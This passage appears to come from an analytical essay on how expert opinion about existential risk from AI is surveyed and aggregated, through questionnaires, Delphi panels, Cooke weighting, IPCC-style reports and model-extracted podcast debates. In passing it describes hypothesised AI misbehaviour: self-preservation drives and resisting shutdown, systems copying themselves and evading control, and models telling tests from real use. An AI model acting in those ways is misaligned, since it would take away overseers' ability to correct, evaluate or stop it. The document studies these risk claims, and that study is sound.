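The three groups were closest on self-preservation drives, where their averages differed by less than 0.4 points, but differed by more than 1.6 points on whether people can always turn AIs off. On these figures, safety researchers and their colleagues disagree more about whether people could stop advanced systems than about what those systems will try to do.

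The safety group probably had only seven members, since each of its averages is a whole number divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7, for instance). In a group that small, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would have moved the average by almost 0.6. The comparison between academics and industry is a little more reliable, and those two groups rated most of the statements similarly.

Field also found that people who expected AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to think the risks overstated and to trust the off switch. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe, which he calls the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. Views also varied with when, if ever, people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never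 wanted it built rated it 1.8.

Field's evidence is too weak to show that these clusters are two distinct worldviews, as he describes them. He linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters. It would be a mistake to sort experts into two camps and guess their view of one premise from their view of another.

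### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Many of Field's respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. In the survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (seeking power and avoiding shutdown in pursuit of almost any goal) or had heard only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), but only 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

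People who knew the terms also worried more. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises, in which case teaching the research would do more than further debate.

But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about scalable oversight. The safety researchers also complicate the comparison. About 26 respondents knew the term, and about four of them trusted the off switch. The seven safety researchers' answers to that statement averaged 1.29, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, excluding them leaves about four of 19 who trusted the off switch, or 21%, which is still well below 41%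 but rests on the answers of four people.

Unfamiliarity doesn't reliably produce scepticism either. Most people who didn't know scalable oversight well did not agree that we can always turn AIs off. And 51% expected self-preservation drives, while 63% hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence". If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted much of the idea while hardly knowing the term.

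The survey included one experiment that could have tested the causal claim directly. Field assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings, then presented the nine statements again. Three of the readings warned about advanced technology, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, was the comparison. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the weak result does not show that a proper course would fail to raise concern.

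Larger samples come from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, in 2023 researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same as the median for all respondents. People can think about a subject without knowing its literature, but the result is still evidence against the idea that scepticism is mostly ignorance.

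Self-selection could even create the pattern Field found. If sceptics who know the safety literature well think such surveys are a waste of time and don't answer them, the sceptics who do answer will look uninformed, even if sceptics are well informed on average. At least one prominent critic of AI Impacts refused to answer its survey because he objected to the questions.

### The same event in different words

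AI Impacts ran its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three versions of the question chosen at random. The versions differed in the cause or the time period.

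| What causes the outcome, and by when | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, at any time | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

No one could give all three of these answers without contradicting themselves. Losing control of an AI system is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. The versions were assigned at random, so a difference in opinion between the groups is an unlikely explanation. In the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader one that includes it, presumably because the details make it easier to imagine.

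Grace concludes from the medians that the typical respondent puts the risk at 5% or more however the question is worded, and that modest conclusion holds up. But the share of respondents who gave at least 10% varied from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the question, according to DailyAI, so a journalist could write either "about a third" or "more than half" and be roughly right. Wording also matters when a claim is broken into pathways, because if naming a pathway makes it seem more likely, respondents' estimates for the pathways may add up to more than their own estimate of the total.

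Wording has affected forecasts of AI progress much more. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents gave it an even chance of arriving within 45 years. Others were asked when machines could fully automate all human labour, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls a logically similar question, and their answer was 122 years. The gap remained in the 2024 survey, with forecasts of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. An expert's opinion about whether powerful AI is near may therefore depend on whether the question is about tasks or jobs.

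A fourth question asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, gives the full wording.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear existential risk. He especially objected to the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven,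 a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism.

Grace replied that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She also pointed out that AI Impacts varies the wording of its questions to see whether it matters.

Dietterich's objection applies more to how people report such answers than to the question itself. Like Carlsmith's later premises, the question has to assume that an earlier step has happened. If a researcher gives high-level machine intelligence a 20% chance of ever existing, and an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance if it does, her overall figure for that pathway is 2%. A headline that quotes 10% overstates her estimate fivefold. But Dietterich's objection also shows that respondents need a way to reject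 the assumption, since otherwise they must either answer a question they think is misconceived or drop out. Van Erven's complaint is harder to satisfy. The one version of the question that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest median.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected its most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main results. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

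The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%, so the median can double when a small share of respondents move from 5% to 10%. Someone who wants to know whether opinions have changed should look at the whole distribution.

That distribution remains extremely wide. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to a chart that Hanania discusses in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The chart does not support his claim that the field can't agree on anything, because it shows only answers about the conclusion of the risk argument, not its premises. The answers also predate the hacking incidents of 2026, so they can't show how researchers reacted to those incidents.

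### People who do not answer

A survey with a 10% response rate misses the opinions of 90% of the researchers invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also noted that the organisers did not invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds respondents.

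In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano worked out how much difference this could make. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, he estimated, the true share would be about 20%. In general, if a share s of respondents is worried, and worried people are r times as likely to answer, then

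true share = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

With s = 0.4 and r = 3, the result is 0.4/2.2, or 18%. The same bias would reduce the 51% in the 2024 survey to about 26%, and the 77% of Field's respondents who thought researchers should be concerned to about 53%, still a majority.

Grace thinks a massive bias is unlikely. The invitation to the 2023 survey described its subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also unchanged among people who had hardly thought about the subject, which suggests that activists didn't produce the result. This evidence doesn't cover the views of people who never opened the email, and Grace accepts that some bias remains.

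Replacing the experts with language models would solve the problem of unanswered email, but it would create a worse one by showing a consensus that does not exist among the experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the general extinction question. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the human answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written, including the published surveys.

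### Agreement scales and probabilities

Field asked people how far they agreed, while AI Impacts asked how probable an event was. Agreement ratings are quicker to give and work for premises about values, but they don't show how likely the person thinks the event is. AI Impacts had this problem itself when it listed ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asked readers whether they found each one compelling. One reader complained that the poll did not separate "existential risk is possible" from "existential risk is likely". He had answered as if it meant "likely", so he often said no. Someone who gave every argument a 5% chance of being right could have answered yes to all ten or no to all ten, depending on which meaning they assumed.

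An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews has the same weakness. The site asked 103 AI researchers whether a system capable of improving itself could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% answered "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" and 7.8% "not at all plausible". "Somewhat plausible" could mean a probability of 2% or 40%. The opening lines of Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* report that almost two-thirds consider a major risk within five years plausible, and omit the condition about self-improvement.

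A single word can greatly change how people answer on an agreement scale. A researcher who thinks people could turn off a misbehaving AI 95% of the time should disagree with Field's statement that we can "always" do so, and their answer would be close to that of a colleague who puts the figure at 5%. The statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in five years but isn't worried has no good answer.

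Estimates of probability can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 forecasting study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to put the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of almost a million. Grace doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something so small, and notes that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. It is unclear which format comes closer to what people believe, but a study that uses only one can't show whether the format changed the answers.

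Neither kind of question measures which risks researchers worry about most. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about deepfakes. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers rated AI making false information easier to spread as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries, and 3% named existential risk as their main one.

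### Checks for a questionnaire

- Choose the groups before collecting any answers, and select people by their work rather than their opinions. Report each group separately and say how many people it contained.
- Test knowledge by asking about the idea. A respondent may understand perfectly well why a system would resist shutdown without ever having met the words "instrumental convergence".
- Put one claim in each question. Ask when AGI will arrive, and ask separately whether people should worry about it now.
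- If a question assumes a condition, ask how likely the condition is, and let respondents reject it and explain why.
- Replace "possible", "plausible" and "always" with a probability wherever the premise is a forecast. Accept answers well below 1%, and give a random part of the sample the "1 in X" format.
- Give random halves of the sample a broad event and a narrower one that it includes. If the narrower event gets the higher probability, the wording is affecting the answers, and small differences elsewhere in the survey deserve little weight.
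- Before sending the questionnaire out, ask a few people to think aloud as they fill it in. AI Impacts does this to find out what respondents take the questions to mean.
- Afterwards, work out how large a response bias would overturn the main finding. For the true share behind the 51% in the 2024 survey to be as low as 10%, worried researchers would have to be about nine times as likely to reply as everyone else.

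## Collecting judgments: Delphi rounds, assessment reports and recorded debates

A questionnaire sent out once records what people think before they have heard each other's reasons. Some of the disagreement it finds may come from a misread definition, or from a result that only some respondents know about. It also misses everyone who doesn't respond. Four other methods address some of these problems, but they require very different amounts of resources.

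| Method | What happens | Main cost | What agreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Experts rate the same items several times and read each other's anonymous reasons in between. | Months of the experts' time | Ratings are close after everyone has seen the arguments. |
| Cooke's method | An analyst tests experts on questions with known answers and gives good scorers more weight. | Finding suitable test questions | The method produces one combined estimate whether or not the experts agree. |
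| Assessment report | Experts review the published research and settle on wording. | Months or years of work by a hundred or more people | The contributors can live with the wording. |
| Analysis of recorded debates | Researchers extract premises from what people have already said. | Computing and checking | The researchers found no contradiction between the speakers' premises. |

### Delphi rounds

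The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early application it asked experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. A Delphi study usually has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone, giving ratings and reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names.
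3. The experts revise their ratings or leave them as they are.
4. The organisers repeat the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the ratings stop moving.

Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor's opinion carries no extra weight and nobody has to back down in public. But an expert who moves towards the middle may have found the others' reasons convincing, or may just dislike being the odd one out. The ratings look the same either way, so the organisers also need to ask experts why they changed their ratings.

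*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran from September to November 2025. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, and 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings, one another's comments and a language model's summaries of those comments.

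The severity scale had five levels and covered ten kinds of harm. Two of the ten are easy to put into numbers:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
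| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

After a pilot test, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits none of the five levels. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among the levels according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

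Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
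| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The risk closest to Carlsmith's argument, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with pragmatic efforts.

"18 of 24" sounds more alarming than it should, partly because the threshold, a loss of $100 billion, is low. That is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which is itself only a step towards his catastrophe. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the researchers point out that those tournaments used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths.

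The averages also don't show what a typical expert believes. If eight experts out of ten give a risk 5% and the other two give it 80%, the average is 20%. Something like this may have happened here, because the researchers found that the experts disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures into one overall probability. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but the researchers warn against this inference because they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under either of the first two rows of the table.

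### What the panel agreed on

The researchers applied their consensus rule to ratings, from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. They did not apply it to severity. The rule requires at least 90% of the ratings to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it. That majority is more than 60% in the paper's methods section but more than 50% in its supplement.

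The discrepancy can change the result. Suppose 50 experts rate how responsible governments are for a risk. Thirty of them give a 4, eight a 3, eight a 5 and four a 2. The median is 4, and 46 of the ratings (92%) are within a point of it. Exactly 60% equal the median, so the panel reaches consensus under the supplement's rule but falls one rating short under the other.

The finding about 18 of 24 risks is therefore not a consensus on severity as the study defines it. The experts did reach consensus on most of the ratings that made developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible. They also agreed much more often about extreme vulnerability than about moderate vulnerability. Where the median was 5, 81% of the ratings met the rule, compared with 14% where it was 3. The rule should be easier to meet at a median of 3, since three of the five possible ratings are within a point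 of 3 and only two are within a point of 5. A median of 3 may often have been a midpoint between experts with quite different views.

The researchers think the two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Better data could show who is exposed to a risk, since that is mostly a factual question. Whether a company that rents out computing power is responsible for how customers use it is mostly a question about values.

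The study is least informative about premises because its 24 items are whole risks. The researchers concede in a footnote that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same threshold. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes three pathways, through malicious people, misaligned systems, and plain failure. Two experts could both put the risk at 20%, one because terrorists might ask a chatbot about viruses and the other because systems might copy themselves and evade control.

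The comments suggest that this happened. One expert, commenting on AI that pursues its own goals, foresaw sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by systems able to do a week or two of engineering work alone. Another expected losses in the billions from many slightly misaligned agents. A third argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values "imprinted into the model". These experts disagree about separate premises, but the severity ratings record each expert's view only as a few percentages.

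The researchers chose broad categories because narrower ones would have overburdened the panel. For each risk, they asked for 2 severity distributions, 14 ratings of the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups, and 14 ratings of the vulnerability of industries. An expert who claimed knowledge of eight risks, about the average, could face 240 questions. But a Delphi study of one risk could include questions about premises. Four pathways with six conditional premises each would require 24 probability estimates per round, and the experts could read each other's reasons for each premise separately. For disagreements that remain after the last round, the researchers suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly investigate why they disagree.

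### Weighting experts by their record

A Delphi study counts every expert equally, including those whose judgment is poor. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests the experts' judgment. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For every question, each expert estimates three numbers that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

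The three numbers divide the possible values into four bands. Over many questions, the true value should fall in the bottom band 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bands 45% of the time, and in the top band 5% of the time. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s, over N seed questions:

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

D is 0 if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least as large by bad luck. (For four bands, statisticians read it off the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

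Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, the true values fall in the four bands 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a D of 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert is overconfident. The counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so half the true values fall outside the range that should have contained 90% of them. This gives a D of 10.6 and a score of 0.014.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be informative, so the analyst also computes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that experts below a chosen calibration cutoff get no weight. If the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the first would still have about 30 times the second's weight.

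Scientists have used the method to assess volcanoes and to estimate how much melting ice sheets could raise sea levels. They could write seed questions for those subjects because satellites measure the ice every year and volcanoes erupt fairly often. No AI takeover has happened, so an analyst can't write seed questions about past ones. The analyst could ask about next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of security incidents reported by the end of the year, but someone who predicts those well may have no special insight into whether governments could contain a rogue system. Benchmark questions have some bearing on Carlsmith's premise about when APS systems become feasible, but hardly any on his premise about whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity.

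Small probabilities are also hard to check. Ten seed questions can reveal that an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but testing whether the events she calls 1-in-1,000 really are that rare would take thousands of questions.

Cooke's method is also a poor guide to where experts agree, since it replaces their answers with a single distribution determined mostly by the best scorers. An analyst who wants to find disagreements has to publish the individual answers as well. The weights are then useful, because a premise on which all the well-calibrated experts agree is better supported than one with the same average on which they are split.

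### Negotiated assessments

Climate scientists mostly settle what they agree on by negotiating a text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, has produced six full assessments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the process. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors to balance expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors discuss the evidence in working groups over many months, without voting. If they can't agree, they describe the alternative interpretations and record dissent. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

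Under the IPCC's guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives high confidence. Intermediate combinations have no fixed formula, so authors have to use their judgment.

A second scale expresses probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence is rated separately, so authors can have high confidence that something is unlikely, or low confidence in any estimate at all. In its 2021 report, the IPCC said that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It attached low confidence to this because scientists do not understand the collapse of ice sheets well.

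Rating evidence separately from agreement, as the IPCC does, would be useful for AI risk. Hinton and Hubinger roughly agree on the chance of extinction within a decade. Under a Delphi rule, their answers would count simply as consensus, whereas in IPCC terms they would be some agreement on limited evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, is the closest AI equivalent to an IPCC report. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a full draft. The senior advisers included Hinton and Dietterich. Dietterich had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because of how it framed its questions, so experts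 who object to a survey may still be willing to debate a text.

The contributors do not have to endorse the result. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", and according to a disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of any contributor or government, or even of its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had final responsibility for it. A sentence in the report therefore shows that the writers thought it a fair account of the research after many critics had seen it, but not that a hundred experts believe it.

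Bengio and colleagues describe disputes in ordinary words. They write that economists disagree about how much AI will affect jobs, with some expecting new jobs to make up for lost ones and others thinking that automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. A reader can't tell how many economists are on each side or how confident they are. Bengio and colleagues also call it uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more, which may mean that no one has a firm view rather than that experts disagree. The report's introduction states that most experts expect AI to keep improving, but it doesn't give a number.

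Its treatment of loss of control is closer to a set of premises. The executive summary defines the outcome as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It makes three claims: current systems lack the necessary capabilities; they are getting better at relevant tasks such as working autonomously; and models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities. Yampolskiy and LeCun could probably both accept all three, at least as a description of the evidence at the end of 2025. None of these claims gives a probability of catastrophe, which may be why such a varied group could publish them.

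The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't reflect the hack of Hugging Face seven months later. An annual report is still much faster than an IPCC assessment, which takes five years or more.

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who belonged to the 2026 report's writing group, calls the series the best available synthesis of evidence but thinks it reports existing agreement rather than forming consensus. In his view, no established process helps AI researchers reach agreement on policy questions, and he wants NeurIPS to provide one. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, has a strong reputation among scientists, and could use its online reviewing system to include people who can't travel. He argues that the summits where governments discuss AI are too political for this. At the 2023 summit the American vice president spoke about threats to humanity,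 and at the 2025 summit her successor said he had not come to talk about safety.

Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that they need not agree on everything, and that an honest process would record where they don't. This reply is stronger for premises than for conclusions. A conference would very likely fail to agree on a probability of extinction, but it might well agree that existing tests can't rule out a particular capability.

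The choice of NeurIPS is more doubtful. AI companies help fund the conference, employ many of its attendees and have an interest in the policies that would follow. Bommasani thinks that rules on conflicts of interest can manage this. AI Impacts and Field also surveyed mostly NeurIPS authors. Margaret Mitchell complained that one such survey had passed over the main AI ethics conferences, and her complaint would apply here too. The IPCC partly avoids this problem because a bureau chooses its authors from many disciplines. Bommasani wrote before the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI, modelled partly on the IPCC.

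Some campaigners want expert consensus to have legal force. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. A treaty with such a condition would have to define who counts as a scientist, which claim they must agree on and how to measure their agreement. A panel of 100 with a 90% threshold could lift the ban over the objections of ten members, while a panel that had to reach reasoned agreement without votes might allow a few determined people to keep the ban in place forever. Companies and governments would also try much harder to influence the membership of a panel that could end a ban than of one that only writes reports.

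A treaty could instead make lifting the ban depend on specific premises, such as the claim that developers can reliably retrain a system that has acquired an unintended goal. Experts could then examine the evidence for one claim at a time. But they would still have to judge whether the listed premises were enough for safety, and a government that wanted to lift the ban would have an incentive to keep the list short.

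### Recorded debates

All these methods need experts who will give up their time, and some of the most influential people in the debate never will. But many of them have explained their views at length in public. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract premises from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. They covered episodes 1 to 493 except for two that were unavailable, from April 2018 to March 2026. The analysis goes step by step:

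1. Summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out the host.
2. List the guest's conclusions, the premises behind each one and the way the premises combine. Label every premise by type, and mark whether the guest stated it or only implied it.
3. Sort the conclusions by topic, and as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.
4. Pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. Ask whether one person could hold both. If not, they conflict.
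5. For each conflicting pair, find the premises that contradict each other and label each contradiction by type.
6. Decide which contradictions are roots. A contradiction is not a root if it would disappear once the speakers had settled another one.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, carry out the work separately at each step. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers and makes the final decision.

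The second step involves some guesswork, because speakers leave out what seems obvious to them. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one unstated premise. Yampolskiy, for instance, compared keeping a superintelligence safe to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. The models added the premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Speakers left 42.5% of value premises unstated, compared with about 5% of forecasts.

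On existential risk, the researchers had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Pairing optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers gave 9,182 pairs, of which 82% conflicted. The next table shows the types of root disagreement the models found. The baseline is the share each type would have if contradictions arose in proportion to how often that type of premise came up. The definition row was calculated by subtraction from 100%.

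| Type | Share of root disagreements | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Speakers talked about facts more than anything else but disagreed about them only half as often as expected from the baseline. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected. Koçak and colleagues repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the conclusions, and the differences for the first four types were too large to put down to chance.

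The pattern varies between AI debates. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements. On AI companions, only about a quarter of the optimistic and pessimistic pairs conflicted, and values and definitions seemed to matter more, though the sample was too small to be sure. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cited evidence that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the evidence, but he considered human company better in itself.

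The models found seven contradictions between LeCun and Yampolskiy and classed three of them as roots. One is a forecast about whether capability will grow gradually, one is a causal claim about whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and one concerns the historical record. On the last, LeCun says countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that existential risks allow no second chance. The models treated the other four contradictions as consequences of the disagreement about the forecast. In one of these, LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe by improving them for decades, and Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

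This map is helpful, but the models have arguably counted one disagreement twice and given it two different types. The second and third roots both set a claim of LeCun's against Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. LeCun could easily accept that premise, since extinction is irreversible. He and Yampolskiy disagree about whether a failure would grow to that scale before anything stopped it.

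It is also unclear whether the other four contradictions depend on the forecast. Even if Yampolskiy came to agree that capability will arrive gradually, he could still argue that a system able to rewrite itself can escape any guarantee. The number of roots, and therefore the percentages in the table, depends on many thousands of decisions about whether one contradiction depends on another.

People checked only some of the models' work. Two doctoral students extracted conclusions and premises from 30 of the summaries by hand, then judged the models' versions. In November 2025 they had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning and found arguments that the models had missed. After Koçak and colleagues improved the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract an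 argument from a summary, though new summaries would have made a better test. It is little evidence that the summaries were faithful to the interviews, and no evidence that the models identified contradictions and roots correctly.

The available check on those later steps is whether the two models agreed. In the existential risk debate, both found the same contradiction 74% of the time and placed it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time. When they found the same one, they gave it the same type in 85% of cases. The large differences in the table could still hold despite errors on that scale, but a gap of one or two percentage points would mean little.

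One host invited the guests, who include investors and entrepreneurs as well as AI researchers, so they are not a sample of experts either. An interview from 2018 counts the same as one from 2026. Because every optimistic conclusion is paired with every pessimistic one, a guest with six conclusions appears in six times as many pairs as a guest with one. The percentages therefore describe the arguments that listeners heard and don't measure how many experts hold each view.

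Disputes about what counts as evidence also don't fit well into the five types. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued on the podcast that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and therefore closer to religion than to science. His argument concerns how to judge premises, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that such disputes may merit separate analysis.

The method is weakest as a guide to agreement. It records a contradiction when two speakers make incompatible claims, but it cannot show whether a speaker who never mentions a premise accepts it, rejects it or has never thought about it. In interviews and Delphi questionnaires, researchers can ask directly. They could also send debate speakers the premises that the models attributed to them, including unstated ones, along with those that only their opponents mentioned, and ask for a credence in each. LeCun, for example, could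 say in a few minutes whether he accepts that an existential failure allows no second chance.

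## Comparing the answers premise by premise

Once several people have given a credence for every premise, a table of their answers can show where they disagree. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) links to a dozen of the reviews and tabulates the reviewers' credences.

Two of the reviewers put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 2%. The philosopher David Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems (Carlsmith's term for capable, planning, strategically aware AI) would become feasible by then, but a 95% chance of a trillion dollars of damage if they did and the premises in between were also true. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. Their case resembles that of the two invented experts, who both reported 9% but disagreed about every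 premise.

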